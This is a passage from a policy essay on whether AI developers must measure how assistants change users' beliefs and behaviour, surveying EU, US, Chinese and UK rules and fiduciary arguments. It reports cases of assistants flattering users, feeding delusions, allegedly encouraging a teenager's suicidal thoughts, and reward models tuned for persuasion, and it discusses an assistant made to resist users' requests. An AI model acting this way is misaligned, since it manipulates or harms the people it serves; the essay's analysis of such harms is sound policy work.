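These protections help least with severe cases, because a clinician checking a classifier's accuracy must know whom to contact. The developer can reduce the intrusion by contacting a small random sample of users and asking their permission before anyone discusses their chats. It can also send the same invitation to flagged and unflagged users, so that neither the recipient nor anyone else who sees the message can infer from it that software detected signs of delusion.

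### Using the results to persuade

A record of which conversations changed people's minds can also be used to train a more persuasive model. In their 2025 trials, Hackenburg and colleagues trained a reward model, which scores possible replies, on earlier conversations and the changes of opinion that followed. The assistant then drafted several replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. With this method, a small, freely available model became about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

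Privacy protections can't stop a company from using monitoring data to persuade people. Differential privacy hides individuals' data, but the company only needs to know what works on average. It could test twenty versions of its assistant and release the one that made people most hostile to regulating AI, without publishing anything about any user.

Banning outcome monitoring wouldn't prevent this misuse either, because a company can pay volunteers for the same information, as the researchers did. But routine monitoring would provide it more cheaply, and about the company's own users.

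A developer that sells advertising has another reason to use the data. Survey answers could show which users were becoming more trusting or less sure of their own judgment, and so perhaps easier to sell to. OpenAI tells advertisers to obtain any legally required consent before sending it reports of purchases, but OpenAI could combine those reports with survey answers if it changed its policy.

A developer can reduce both dangers by separating the monitoring team from the training team. The monitoring team would keep the individual records and share only its findings, for example that a new version makes false beliefs about medicines more common. The training team needs those findings to fix the assistant. The developer should also rule out using changes in users' opinions as a reward in training or to target advertisements. It could put that promise in the consent form and let an outside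 auditor check that it was kept. In Europe, explicit consent applies only to specified purposes, so breaking the promise could also break the law.

### Demands from governments and courts

Separating teams doesn't protect the data from outsiders with legal powers. A government might want a list of people whose opinion of it had worsened, and a divorce lawyer might want the other spouse's answers about the marriage. In the Meta case, as Fieldfisher explains, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company can't rely on its legitimate interests to pass data to law enforcement and needs a legal obligation to do so. The ruling restricts voluntary sharing but doesn't protect data when the law compels disclosure.

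If a developer deletes data quickly, there is less for others to demand, but a developer that surveys people after six months has to be able to link each person's answers for at least that long. A court can also suspend deletion. In May 2025 an American judge ordered OpenAI to keep chats that it would otherwise have deleted, because *The New York Times* and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement. OpenAI's duty to keep new chats lasted until September. In November the court ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, although the people who wrote them had nothing to do with the dispute.

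A court can't order a developer to hand over survey answers or browsing records it never collected. That is a good reason to measure average effects with a few thousand volunteers and to avoid tracking users on other websites altogether.

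## What does the law require developers to measure?

As of December 2026, no rule in force in the European Union or the United States clearly requires the developer of a general assistant to measure whether the assistant changes what users believe or do. Most current duties concern what an assistant writes, signs of suicidal thoughts in users' messages, and serious incidents that have already happened. EU guidance for the most advanced models lists a model's effects as something a company may study. From January 2027, OpenAI will have to assess risks to the mental well-being of ChatGPT's users. Neither the guidance nor OpenAI's obligation calls for a comparison that could show whether the assistant caused a change in users.

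The GDPR limits how developers may collect data about users' beliefs and behaviour but doesn't require them to monitor outcomes. NIST's AI 800-4 describes monitoring but is not legally binding.

### The EU's ban on manipulation

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies when the technique appreciably weakens people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or poverty in a similar way.

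Both bans apply to the companies that sell AI systems and the organisations that use them. They took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, did not change that date. Fines can reach 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

To show that an assistant caused many people to take decisions they would not otherwise have taken, a regulator would ideally compare users of one version with similar users of another. Article 5 prohibits the conduct but doesn't require a company to run that comparison or to monitor for manipulation at all. A regulator could also act without the comparison, because harm need only be likely. Records of an assistant threatening or deceiving vulnerable users might be enough.

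The ban probably would not cover the case of the husband who left his wife after months of sympathetic chats. The assistant had only his side of the story and agreed with it. That may have been bad for him, but it is hard to describe as a purposefully manipulative technique.

The EU's ban on manipulation doesn't require providers to watch for misuse, although the 2026 amendment shows that lawmakers can attach such a duty to a ban. From 2 December 2026, the amendment prohibits AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. A provider that doesn't intend its system to make such material must still have reasonable safeguards if that output is foreseeable, and must correct misuse that it observes or that others report.

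### Monitoring of high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act also requires providers to keep monitoring a product after it is on sale. *Chapter IX* of the Act defines this "post-market monitoring" as collecting and reviewing experience of a system's use to identify any need for corrective or preventive action. That definition is broad enough to include surveys and experiments.

Article 72 of the Act requires providers to systematically collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime. The data must allow the provider to check whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, which include accuracy, human oversight and the management of risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. A provider might need to study effects on people to manage some of those risks, but Article 72 doesn't specifically require it.

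A general assistant is usually outside this duty anyway, because whether a system is high-risk depends largely on its intended purpose. If the insurance company bought software to rank applicants for the claims handler's old job, that software would be high-risk, but the assistant she talked to about resigning would not be. Systems intended to influence how people vote are also listed as high-risk, but an assistant that answers a voter's question about corporate tax is not intended for that.

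The omnibus has delayed the rules that define and regulate high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay doesn't expressly cover the monitoring duty in Article 72, which is in a different chapter, but that duty has little or nothing to apply to until the classification rules take effect. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their designs change significantly.

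The original Act required the Commission to adopt a compulsory template for providers' monitoring plans. Under the amendment, the Commission only has to issue guidance that includes a template, by 2 September 2027. It could use that guidance to recommend that providers measure effects on people.

### Models with systemic risk

Article 55 of the AI Act applies more directly to the companies behind the leading assistants. It covers general-purpose models with systemic risk, broadly those at least as capable as the most advanced models. The Act presumes a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain good cybersecurity.

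These duties began to apply in August 2025. The AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator, could enforce them fully from 2 August 2026. ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication, reported that the omnibus would not delay that date.

Companies can meet the duties by following a voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta refused. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with Article 55, but can choose another way to do so. Independent experts wrote the relevant part of the code, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They expected it to apply to five to fifteen companies, and warned that hundreds of models might pass the training threshold within a few years.

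#### What Measure 3.5 asks for

Under Measure 3.5 of the code, on post-market monitoring, signatories agree to gather information about a model's "capabilities, propensities, affordances, and/or effects". Capabilities are what the model can do and propensities are what it tends to do. Affordances are features of its setting, such as the tools it can use. Effects are what happens as a result.

The code's "and/or" appears to let signatories study capabilities and propensities without measuring effects.

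The measure gives eleven examples of monitoring methods, which signatories must take into account, though they need not use all of them. They include collecting feedback, providing anonymous reporting channels, searching social media for patterns of use, and analysing records of inputs and outputs while protecting privacy. Clio, the system Anthropic uses to summarise conversations, appears to fit the last of these. Another is supporting scientific research on a model's effects with universities or independent researchers, as OpenAI did in its trial with MIT. None of the examples mentions a control group.

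Companies that run their own assistants must monitor the model as part of the product, not just on its own, so OpenAI has to consider how its models behave in ChatGPT, with its memory and voice features. These companies must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to a version with the fewest safeguards, unless the model qualifies as similar to one already judged safe. This access helps outsiders test the model's outputs but doesn't give them access to users.

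Other parts of the code also allow companies to study effects on people, but don't require it. When a company gathers general information about a risk, it may use interviews or surveys to investigate how models affect people, including vulnerable groups. When it evaluates a particular model, it may use human uplift studies, which compare what people can do with and without the model.

A regulator could still argue that some companies must measure effects. Measure 3.5 requires "appropriate" monitoring, which the code defines as suitable and necessary for assessing and reducing systemic risk. Akbulut and colleagues found in trials that the number of manipulative replies was a poor guide to changes in belief and behaviour. If so, a company that counts only such replies may lack the information it needs to assess manipulation. This is a plausible reading of the code, but a company could reply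 that the drafters deliberately left the choice of method open.

#### Which manipulation counts

Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that every signatory must assess. The other three are loss of control over a model, large-scale cyberattacks, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents. The code defines harmful manipulation as the risk that a model enables "the strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" through means such as persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. The targets must be large numbers of people or individuals who make very important decisions.

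Unlike ordinary ideas of manipulation, this definition includes persuasion. El-Sayed and colleagues would not call an honest argument manipulative, but a large campaign of selective facts could fall under the code even if every fact were true. The code's particular concerns include long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

The definition is narrow in other respects. It would clearly cover a government that used an assistant to turn millions of voters against a tax. The assistant that made a patient feel selfish for wanting antibiotics would fall outside it, because that assistant was neither pursuing a strategy nor targeting a large population. The sycophantic update to GPT-4o in April 2025 reached a very large population, but nobody was using it to target people, so it probably falls outside too.

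Signatories must also look for systemic risks beyond the four, and the code suggests considering public mental health. A company could examine emotional dependence or delusions under that heading. But a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread widely. Dependence on an older or weaker chatbot would be hard to include, even if it affected many people.

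The code then requires signatories to decide whether the risk of manipulation is acceptable, using levels defined by the model's capabilities. They may add other evidence, such as estimates of harm. A signatory can therefore do most of this work by testing in a laboratory how persuasive its model could be, without knowing how often the model persuades people in ordinary use.

#### Reporting serious incidents

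The code is much more precise about incidents. A signatory must report a death within 10 days, and serious harm to someone's physical or mental health within 15 days, of learning that its model was involved or having good reason to suspect that the model led to the harm. The first report must describe the harm and the chain of events, and later reports must analyse the root cause, including the model's outputs. The signatory must provide updates at least every four weeks until the case is resolved and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

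An email like the one Allan Brooks sent to OpenAI could start the 15-day period if it came from a user in Europe and described serious enough harm. The company would then have to investigate. Signatories can't rely entirely on complaints and must also check sources such as news reports, police reports and social media.

Incident reports can't replace outcome monitoring. A company that received only a few reports about each version would not notice if a new feature doubled the rate of a rare harm. It couldn't tell from any single report whether the person would have become ill anyway. The reports also omit changes that nobody regards as an incident, such as a gradual loss of confidence in one's own judgment.

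### ChatGPT as a search engine

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) places extra duties on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that it had designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot in this category, according to Stanciuc (2026), *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*.

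From January 2027, the extra duties will require OpenAI to assess the risks from its service every year and take steps to reduce them. The European Commission lists negative effects on children, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights and elections among these risks. Unlike the code of practice, the DSA does not limit the assessment to risks from the most advanced capabilities. Sycophancy, dependence and misleading political answers could all be relevant.

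This comes closer to outcome monitoring than anything in the AI Act that currently applies, because the company must consider actual as well as foreseeable harm to its users. But the DSA doesn't specify a method, so OpenAI could support its assessment with a randomised trial, or with classifiers and expert opinion. An independent auditor must check whether OpenAI has met its obligations. The auditor could criticise an assessment that offered no evidence about users, but doesn't have to run its own study.

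Outside researchers will also gain new rights to data. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that researchers who pass a vetting process can request data to study systemic risks or to check whether OpenAI's measures against those risks work. Others can use data that is publicly accessible on the service. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch already uses vetted access to investigate whether Google's AI summaries draw readers away from news sites.

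Researchers could use the same right to request data from tests of different ChatGPT versions. This would be valuable because normally only the company can see such tests. But if OpenAI never asked users what they believed, researchers would have to recruit participants and survey them separately.

#### How much of ChatGPT is covered?

The DSA's effect depends on which conversations OpenAI must consider. ChatGPT qualified as a search engine because it can search the web, and OpenAI reported 159.1 million monthly users of that function in the EU. Many chats involve no search, and the husband's complaints about his marriage would not have particularly called for one.

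Vermeulen and Lemoine report that the Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and doesn't appear to have separated its functions in the decision. They compare ChatGPT with Snapchat, where the Commission designated the social network but not private messages. If the Commission followed that precedent, ordinary chats could fall outside the duties.

There is a good argument that the risk assessment should include answers ChatGPT writes without searching. The DSA requires companies to assess risks from a service and its "related systems", and the same model writes the answers either way. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could qualify as a related system. Even if it doesn't, they expect the assessment to examine how OpenAI designs the model and how it selects and ranks sources. Only the Commission, through its supervision, and perhaps a court will settle the matter.

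The narrow reading would exclude some of the conversations that matter most for outcome monitoring. Under it, OpenAI might have to study how ChatGPT presents election news but not how ChatGPT affects someone who discusses a delusion with it every night. The designation covers advertisements in ChatGPT, which OpenAI must include in its risk assessment, but it doesn't apply to Claude.

The AI Office will also supervise AI systems within very large search engines under the AI Act. The European Union says regulators should start with the company's DSA risk assessment and audit when they examine such a system. A weak assessment could therefore leave regulators under both laws with little evidence about users.

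### State laws on companion chatbots

The first US states to regulate companion chatbots have focused on suicide. California's SB 243 (California Legislature, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) applies to anyone who makes such a chatbot available in the state. It has been in effect since 1 January 2026, according to *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety*, by the law firm Nelson Mullins.

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or productivity. ChatGPT and similar assistants seem to fit this definition, since people use them for company as well as for work, though a court might disagree. If another business builds a companion on a developer's model, the business that offers the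 companion to users must comply with the law.

An operator must have a protocol to prevent its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. This requires the operator to monitor conversations as they happen. It must also publish details of the protocol.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention. The report must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe the operator's protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts. It may not contain any other information, including personal information. The office will publish data from the reports.

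Suppose an operator reports 100,000 referrals to crisis services one year and 150,000 the next. The increase could mean that more users were in distress, that the chatbot made some of them worse, or that the operator got better at detecting suicidal messages. The figures don't show whether anyone contacted a crisis service or felt better afterwards. The public also can't calculate a referral rate without knowing how many users the operator has.

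SB 243 requires operators to use "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation". This is unusual because it concerns a user's state of mind and not only the chatbot's words. But measuring how many users have suicidal thoughts doesn't show whether the chatbot caused or relieved those thoughts. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out that the law doesn't define "evidence-based" or "suicidal ideation". One operator could therefore validate its classifier against clinical interviews while another relied on a list of phrases.

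When operators know a user is a child, the law also requires them to remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. The trial by OpenAI and MIT did not test such reminders, and California doesn't require operators to find out whether the reminders reduce harm.

An earlier version of SB 243 would have required regular audits by independent third parties and banned reward systems that encourage addictive use, according to an analysis by the California Legislature. Neither provision is in the final law. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

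New York's law took effect earlier, on 5 November 2025. Under the New York State Senate's *Prohibitions and requirements* (2025), a company may not offer an AI companion without a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including referral to a crisis service. Mitrani adds in *New York’s AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect* that companies must tell users they are talking to an AI and that penalties can reach $15,000 a day.

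Both states therefore require companies to watch for a specific danger, but not for false beliefs, growing dependence or bad decisions. A company could comply fully without learning how its chatbot affects anyone.

### What the Federal Trade Commission asked

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they monitor for harm from chatbots that act as companions, particularly harm to children and teenagers. The orders went to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI.

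The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) gave companies 45 days to describe how they assess negative impacts before and after release, which measures they considered to reduce those impacts, and why they rejected any of them. They also had to report how many people used each product and for how long, by age group, for each month since January 2022. The figures on time had to include the median and the 95th percentile, which would reveal very heavy use that an average could hide.

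The agency also asked what the companies had done to make people chat more often or for longer. It makes sense to ask this alongside the question about harm, because a company that can estimate how a new feature affects time spent could use the same test to study how it affects loneliness.

But the orders did not require companies to measure anything new. They had to answer using "information in Your possession, custody, or control", so a company that had never studied its users' well-being could report that. The FTC mentioned automated review, human review and complaints as examples of detection methods, but not surveys or control groups.

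The FTC issued the orders under a power to conduct studies that have no specific law enforcement purpose. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reports that the agency has since opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies. According to Telecompaper's *FTC confirms investigation into AI companies over safety concerns*, the investigation concerns possible dangers to consumers, and a spokesperson confirmed it without giving details. An investigation could lead to a settlement that requires monitoring, but it creates no general duty for the industry.

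PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that in July the FTC also asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to apply existing law, so it would not in itself require developers to measure whether their assistants change how anyone votes.

### Lawsuits, federal bills and federal override

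States are also using general consumer protection law against AI companies. Nelson Mullins mentions Kentucky's suit against Character.AI, reportedly the first by a state against a companion chatbot company. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026.

Families have also sued. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI in California. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged their son's suicidal thoughts and helped him plan his death. OpenAI denies causing his death.

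These suits do not require anyone to monitor outcomes unless they lead to a court order or settlement that does. Outcome data could still be evidence. If a company advertised its assistant as safe while its own trial showed that a feature increased delusions, the trial would help a state prove deception. It would be less helpful to a family trying to prove that the assistant caused one person's death, because an average can't show what would have happened to that person without the feature.

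Congress has not created a specific duty either. *It's Time for Accountability* (30 November 2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that no federal law specifically requires chatbot companies to test for harm to children or guard against it. The group wants Congress to impose a duty of care, meaning a duty to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to minors. It also wants companies to evaluate how safe their products are for minors and publish the results. A related bill, the AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would make developers liable for harm when they fail to take reasonable care over design or warnings.

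Neither proposal would necessarily require companies to monitor outcomes, because a company might show reasonable care through output testing alone. But if other companies routinely surveyed their users and discovered a harm, a court could decide that a company that never checked for it had been careless.

State legislatures have been more active. They had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026), a report from a technology think tank. Ambrose warns that rules that differ from state to state would be hard for companies to follow.

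In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also called for a single national framework that would not override state laws on child safety. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the California and New York laws remain binding unless Congress overrides them or a court strikes them down.

### China and the United Kingdom

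China has proposed the most direct duty to assess users. In December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules for AI services that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with users. A provider would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are on the service, while protecting their privacy. If it found extreme emotions or addiction, it would have to intervene. It would also have to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and could not design a service with the goal of replacing social contact or encouraging addiction.

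The draft goes further than SB 243 because it covers dependence as well as suicide, but it still doesn't require providers to measure their products' causal effect on users. A provider could find that 3% of users were highly dependent without knowing whether its product had made them so. Assessing each person's emotions, as the draft requires, is much more intrusive than surveying volunteers and would give providers a detailed record of who is vulnerable.

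The British government has so far focused on the content of chatbots' replies. In February 2026 it said it would bring all AI chatbots under the parts of the Online Safety Act that deal with illegal material. The Act already applied to some chatbots, such as those that search the web. The change would make developers responsible for preventing illegal replies, including some that encourage suicide, but would not require them to measure changes in users' beliefs or behaviour.

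### The rules compared

| Rule | Whom it binds | Status in December 2026 | Test outputs? | Watch conversations? | Report incidents? | Measure effects on people? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5 | Providers and organisations using AI | In force | No | No | No | No, though the ban depends on effects |
| AI Act, Article 72 | Providers of high-risk systems | Little practical effect until December 2027 | Yes, through data on performance | Not specified | Yes, under Article 73 | Only if needed to check compliance |
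| AI Act, Article 55, with the code of practice | Providers of the most advanced models; the code binds only signatories | In force | Yes | Optional | Yes | Optional |
| Digital Services Act | OpenAI, for ChatGPT's search function and perhaps its chats | Extra duties apply from January 2027 | Method not specified | Method not specified | No | Must assess risks to well-being; method not specified |
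| California SB 243 | Operators of companion chatbots | In force; annual reports from July 2027 | No | Yes, for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | Only yearly totals of crisis referrals | No |
| New York companion law | Operators of AI companions | In force | No | Yes, for suicidal thoughts and self-harm | No | No |
| FTC orders of 2025 | Seven named companies | Issued September 2025, with 45 days to answer | Disclose existing tests | Disclose existing monitoring | Disclose existing complaint data | Disclose existing assessments |
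| US duty-of-care proposals | Chatbot companies | Not law | Probably | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| China's rules on human-like AI | Providers of emotionally interactive AI | Terms of the December 2025 draft; later status unconfirmed | Yes | Yes | Not specified | Assess emotions and dependence, but not their causes |
| UK chatbot proposal | Chatbot providers | Announced February 2026; later status unconfirmed | Yes, for illegal content | Not specified | No | No |

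## Should outcome monitoring be a legal duty?

There is a good case for a limited duty. A law could require the largest developers to test how major updates affect volunteers and to publish the results, with outsiders choosing the questions. Several other forms of outside scrutiny, including the work of the assessors now inside Anthropic and OpenAI, don't measure effects on users. The case for making every company monitor every user is weak, because this would expose much of users' private lives and reveal little about what caused any changes in their beliefs or behaviour.

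### Lange's argument

The philosopher Benjamin Lange argues in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) that developers have a duty to find out how their assistants affect people. He derives this duty from the fiduciary duties of people such as trustees, who make decisions about matters central to someone's welfare when that person can't adequately protect themselves.

The argument starts from the developer's control over how its assistant behaves, what it remembers and when it intervenes in a worrying conversation. The developer can change any of these overnight. Users can't inspect the training or the monitoring. They also come to rely on the assistant over months, because they have told it about their lives and adjusted it to suit them.

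Control and reliance don't create a fiduciary duty by themselves. Employers, for example, have a lot of power over their employees without being fiduciaries. A fiduciary duty also requires an undertaking, which is an express or implied commitment to act in the other person's interest, on which that person reasonably relies. In Lange's view, a developer makes this commitment by designing an assistant that seems attentive to the user and concerned for them, and a disclaimer in the terms of service doesn't cancel it.

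A fiduciary owes a duty of care, which includes getting the information needed to make good decisions. A trustee who never looks at the accounts has failed the beneficiary even if the investments happen to do well.

Some harms are also visible only across many users. The claims handler read her chats one at a time, and each seemed reasonable. Only the developer could discover that thousands of users had grown more certain of similar decisions in the same way. Lange concludes that a developer that could detect such a pattern but doesn't look for it is in breach, even if no one is harmed.

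The duty covers only what a developer can reasonably find out. Companies have an interest in setting that limit low, so Lange wants reviewers with no commercial ties to them to examine their monitoring systems and cost estimates, and to be free to publish what they find. A company that calls monitoring infeasible but never lets outsiders check has not met the standard.

The monitoring that Lange describes is mostly analysis of conversation records, which can't show whether the assistant caused a change. But the argument extends naturally to outcome monitoring. If a developer must learn what it reasonably can, a company with hundreds of millions of users would struggle to argue that it's unreasonable to survey about 2,200 volunteers when doing so would reveal a three-point difference between two versions. Lange doesn't take this step, and says the argument is not itself a proposal for regulation.

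### Is designing an assistant a kind of promise?

The undertaking is the most doubtful premise. It is plausible for a companion app that tells a lonely user it will always be there, but less so for someone who uses ChatGPT to fix spreadsheets, because a friendly and attentive manner, which a good salesperson also has, is not a promise.

To decide whether a developer has made a commitment, Lange looks at what the assistant was built for, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long the developer expects them to keep using it. A general assistant that someone has used for months, with custom instructions and a store of personal details, would qualify. This may be right for the claims handler, but the developer of her assistant offers the same product to people who ask it one question a year, so whether the developer has made a commitment would depend largely on how each customer used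 it.

Courts may not accept the premise either. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed treating companies such as Facebook and Google as "information fiduciaries" for their users. LPE Project's *Privacy Legislation Not Common Law Duties* noted that no court had yet recognised an information fiduciary, and argued that the idea was more useful as a model for legislation.

A legislature can impose a duty without deciding whether design amounts to a promise. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a duty of care for children that depends only on whether a company could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The group argues against relying on goodwill because large AI companies have kept only half of the general safety commitments they made to the White House in 2023.

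### Khan and Pozen's objections

In *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), Lina Khan and David Pozen made the best-known case against Balkin's proposal. They agreed that large platforms do harm that calls for legal intervention, but doubted that fiduciary duties were the right response. They were writing about Facebook, and some of their objections apply better than others to AI assistants.

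Khan and Pozen's main worry was divided loyalty. *Symposium*, a summary of their article, points out that Facebook's directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that what is good for users is often bad for shareholders when advertisers are the only paying customers. Many people pay for ChatGPT or Claude, which gives the developers more reason to serve them, but OpenAI also shows advertisements to people who don't pay. *A General Defense of Information Fiduciaries*, from the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, replies that the critics misdescribe corporate law and overlook how well fiduciary law has adapted to industries such as asset management.

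A duty to measure avoids much of this problem. Directors can obey a law that requires a survey without putting users' interests ahead of shareholders' in every decision. Lange's wider theory is much more demanding, because it requires a developer to stop training an assistant altogether if the developer can't keep its interest in user engagement from affecting that training.

Khan and Pozen also argued that Facebook is unlike a doctor or lawyer because it provides a communications network rather than expert judgments about individual people, and it doesn't need sensitive information to run that network. This objection is much weaker for an assistant that advises a husband about his marriage, because it needs to know something about the marriage to advise him.

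The point about consent is still strong. Surveys at the time suggested that more than two-thirds of Facebook's users didn't know that it collected data to classify their interests. Few people who use an assistant are likely to know how its developer classifies their chats, so a law that only required more classification would make the consent problem worse.

Finally, Khan and Pozen feared that fiduciary duties would make people complacent about the platforms' power. A monitoring duty carries the same risk, because if a company published reassuring averages every year, lawmakers might feel less need to ask whether a few companies should advise so many people.

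### A duty to know is also a power

Lange concedes that a developer must become able to observe users more closely to detect what they can't see themselves. A legal duty to monitor outcomes would therefore increase the developer's power over users, which was the reason for imposing the duty.

Monitoring also raises the question of what a developer may do with its findings. Suppose a trial showed that an assistant made users more likely to resign from their jobs, and the developer responded by training it to encourage people to stay. Lange discusses a similar case, in which a developer makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because the developer thinks this is better for them. Lange thinks the developer acts wrongly, even if it announces the change and is right about the benefit, because users never authorised it to remake the product around its own idea of what is good for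 them. Changes that the law requires, or that protect children and other people, are acceptable.

This suggests that any legal duty should require companies to measure and disclose their assistants' effects on users, and to correct clear faults such as false medical claims, but shouldn't authorise them to manage people's decisions. The developer could tell users about the assistant's effect on resignations and offer a setting that makes it argue the other side.

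### What drug safety can teach

Medical products have long been monitored after release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which links doctors' observations of individual patients to a drug's effects across the population. The FDA can then add a warning label or, in extreme cases, take the drug off the market.

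Drug regulators need reports after approval because trials before approval are too small to reveal rare harms. If a drug harms a proportion p of patients, the chance of seeing no cases among n patients is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. A trial of 3,000 people with no cases of liver failure therefore can't rule out a rate of one in 1,000. If a million people later take the drug, 1,000 of them could develop liver failure.

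Once a drug is on sale, doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects. Suppose liver failure appears in 10% of reports about a new drug but 2% of reports about other drugs. The fivefold difference gives the regulator a reason to investigate, though it doesn't prove that the drug is responsible, since publicity can prompt more reports.

Reports are most useful when a harm is rare and distinctive. In 1961 doctors connected thalidomide to severe limb defects in babies because such defects were otherwise very rare. Reports are much less useful for common conditions. The painkiller Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks, but many of the older people who took it would have had one anyway. Its manufacturer withdrew it in 2004 after a randomised trial found that people taking it had about twice as many heart attacks and strokes as people taking a placebo.

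The same is probably true of assistants. Developers can discover an unusual kind of delusion through complaints like Allan Brooks's, but they can't learn this way that an update caused a few more resignations, divorces or changes of vote, because people often do these things anyway.

The comparison with drugs fails in other ways. Every tablet of a drug is the same, but an assistant writes a different reply to each person, and its developer keeps changing the model. An hour of help with a spreadsheet and an hour of discussing whether the neighbours are spies are therefore different doses. A drug also has an intended effect, such as lower blood pressure, against which a regulator can weigh its side effects. If a voter asks an assistant about corporate tax and then changes parties, the switch is neither the purpose of the product nor clearly a side effect. Assistant users also have no equivalent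 of the doctor who knows what a patient is taking, examines them before and after, and files a report.

In one respect, a developer is better placed than a drug company to monitor outcomes, because it has an exact record of what each user saw and can randomly assign users to a new version in an afternoon.

The most useful thing to borrow from drug regulation is the FDA's stepwise approach to requiring evidence. Under a 2007 law, the FDA can order a company to study an approved drug only if it decides that reports and routine surveillance won't be enough. It can order a clinical trial only if a less demanding study won't be enough. An AI regulator could likewise start with complaints and conversation records, and require an experiment when these suggest a problem but can't confirm or rule it out.

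Monitoring also needs someone with the power to act on the results. Stein and colleagues report that incident reporting in healthcare works best when it leads to standard corrective actions. Investigations of transport accidents have sharply reduced deaths, but only in high-income countries.

### Objections to a legal duty

#### Surveillance

A law requiring companies to look for changes in users' beliefs could give them an excuse to read more private chats and keep them longer. Lawmakers can largely avoid this by requiring companies to report average results from volunteers, with the privacy protections discussed earlier. Studies of severe cases are more intrusive, so a regulator should order them only when it already has evidence of serious harm.

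#### Weak evidence about causes

Companies might comply with such a duty by counting alarming conversations and reporting the count as an outcome. Regulators might then penalise a company because its assistant attracts unhappy people, which would encourage companies to turn those people away. The law should therefore require a randomised comparison whenever a company chooses between versions of its assistant, and should forbid penalties based only on how a company's users differ from everyone else. These comparisons wouldn't measure the overall effect of assistants, but a duty to test updates would still be worthwhile.

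Some evidence suggests that updates affect users. Lange cites research by De Freitas and colleagues on the companion app Replika, which found that the share of posts about mental health in the app's online community rose about fivefold after the developer changed the companions' behaviour without telling users. People who post in such communities are not typical users, and a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than an experiment. The developer could have run an experiment by first testing the change on a small random group.

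#### Small companies

Outcome monitoring could be impossible as well as expensive for a start-up with 20,000 users, because detecting a half-point difference takes about 78,000 answers, about four times its number of users. The obvious solution is to apply the duty only above a size threshold, such as the 45 million monthly users in the EU's Digital Services Act.

But small companies may be more dangerous. Americans for Responsible Innovation warns that teenagers may move to chatbots with fewer safeguards, often without their parents' knowledge. A threshold should therefore exempt small companies from running surveys and experiments, but not from reporting serious incidents. Many small companies build on another developer's model. Under Lange's principle that duties belong to whoever has the relevant control, the developer would answer for the model and the smaller company for the personality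 and memory it added.

#### Companies grading themselves

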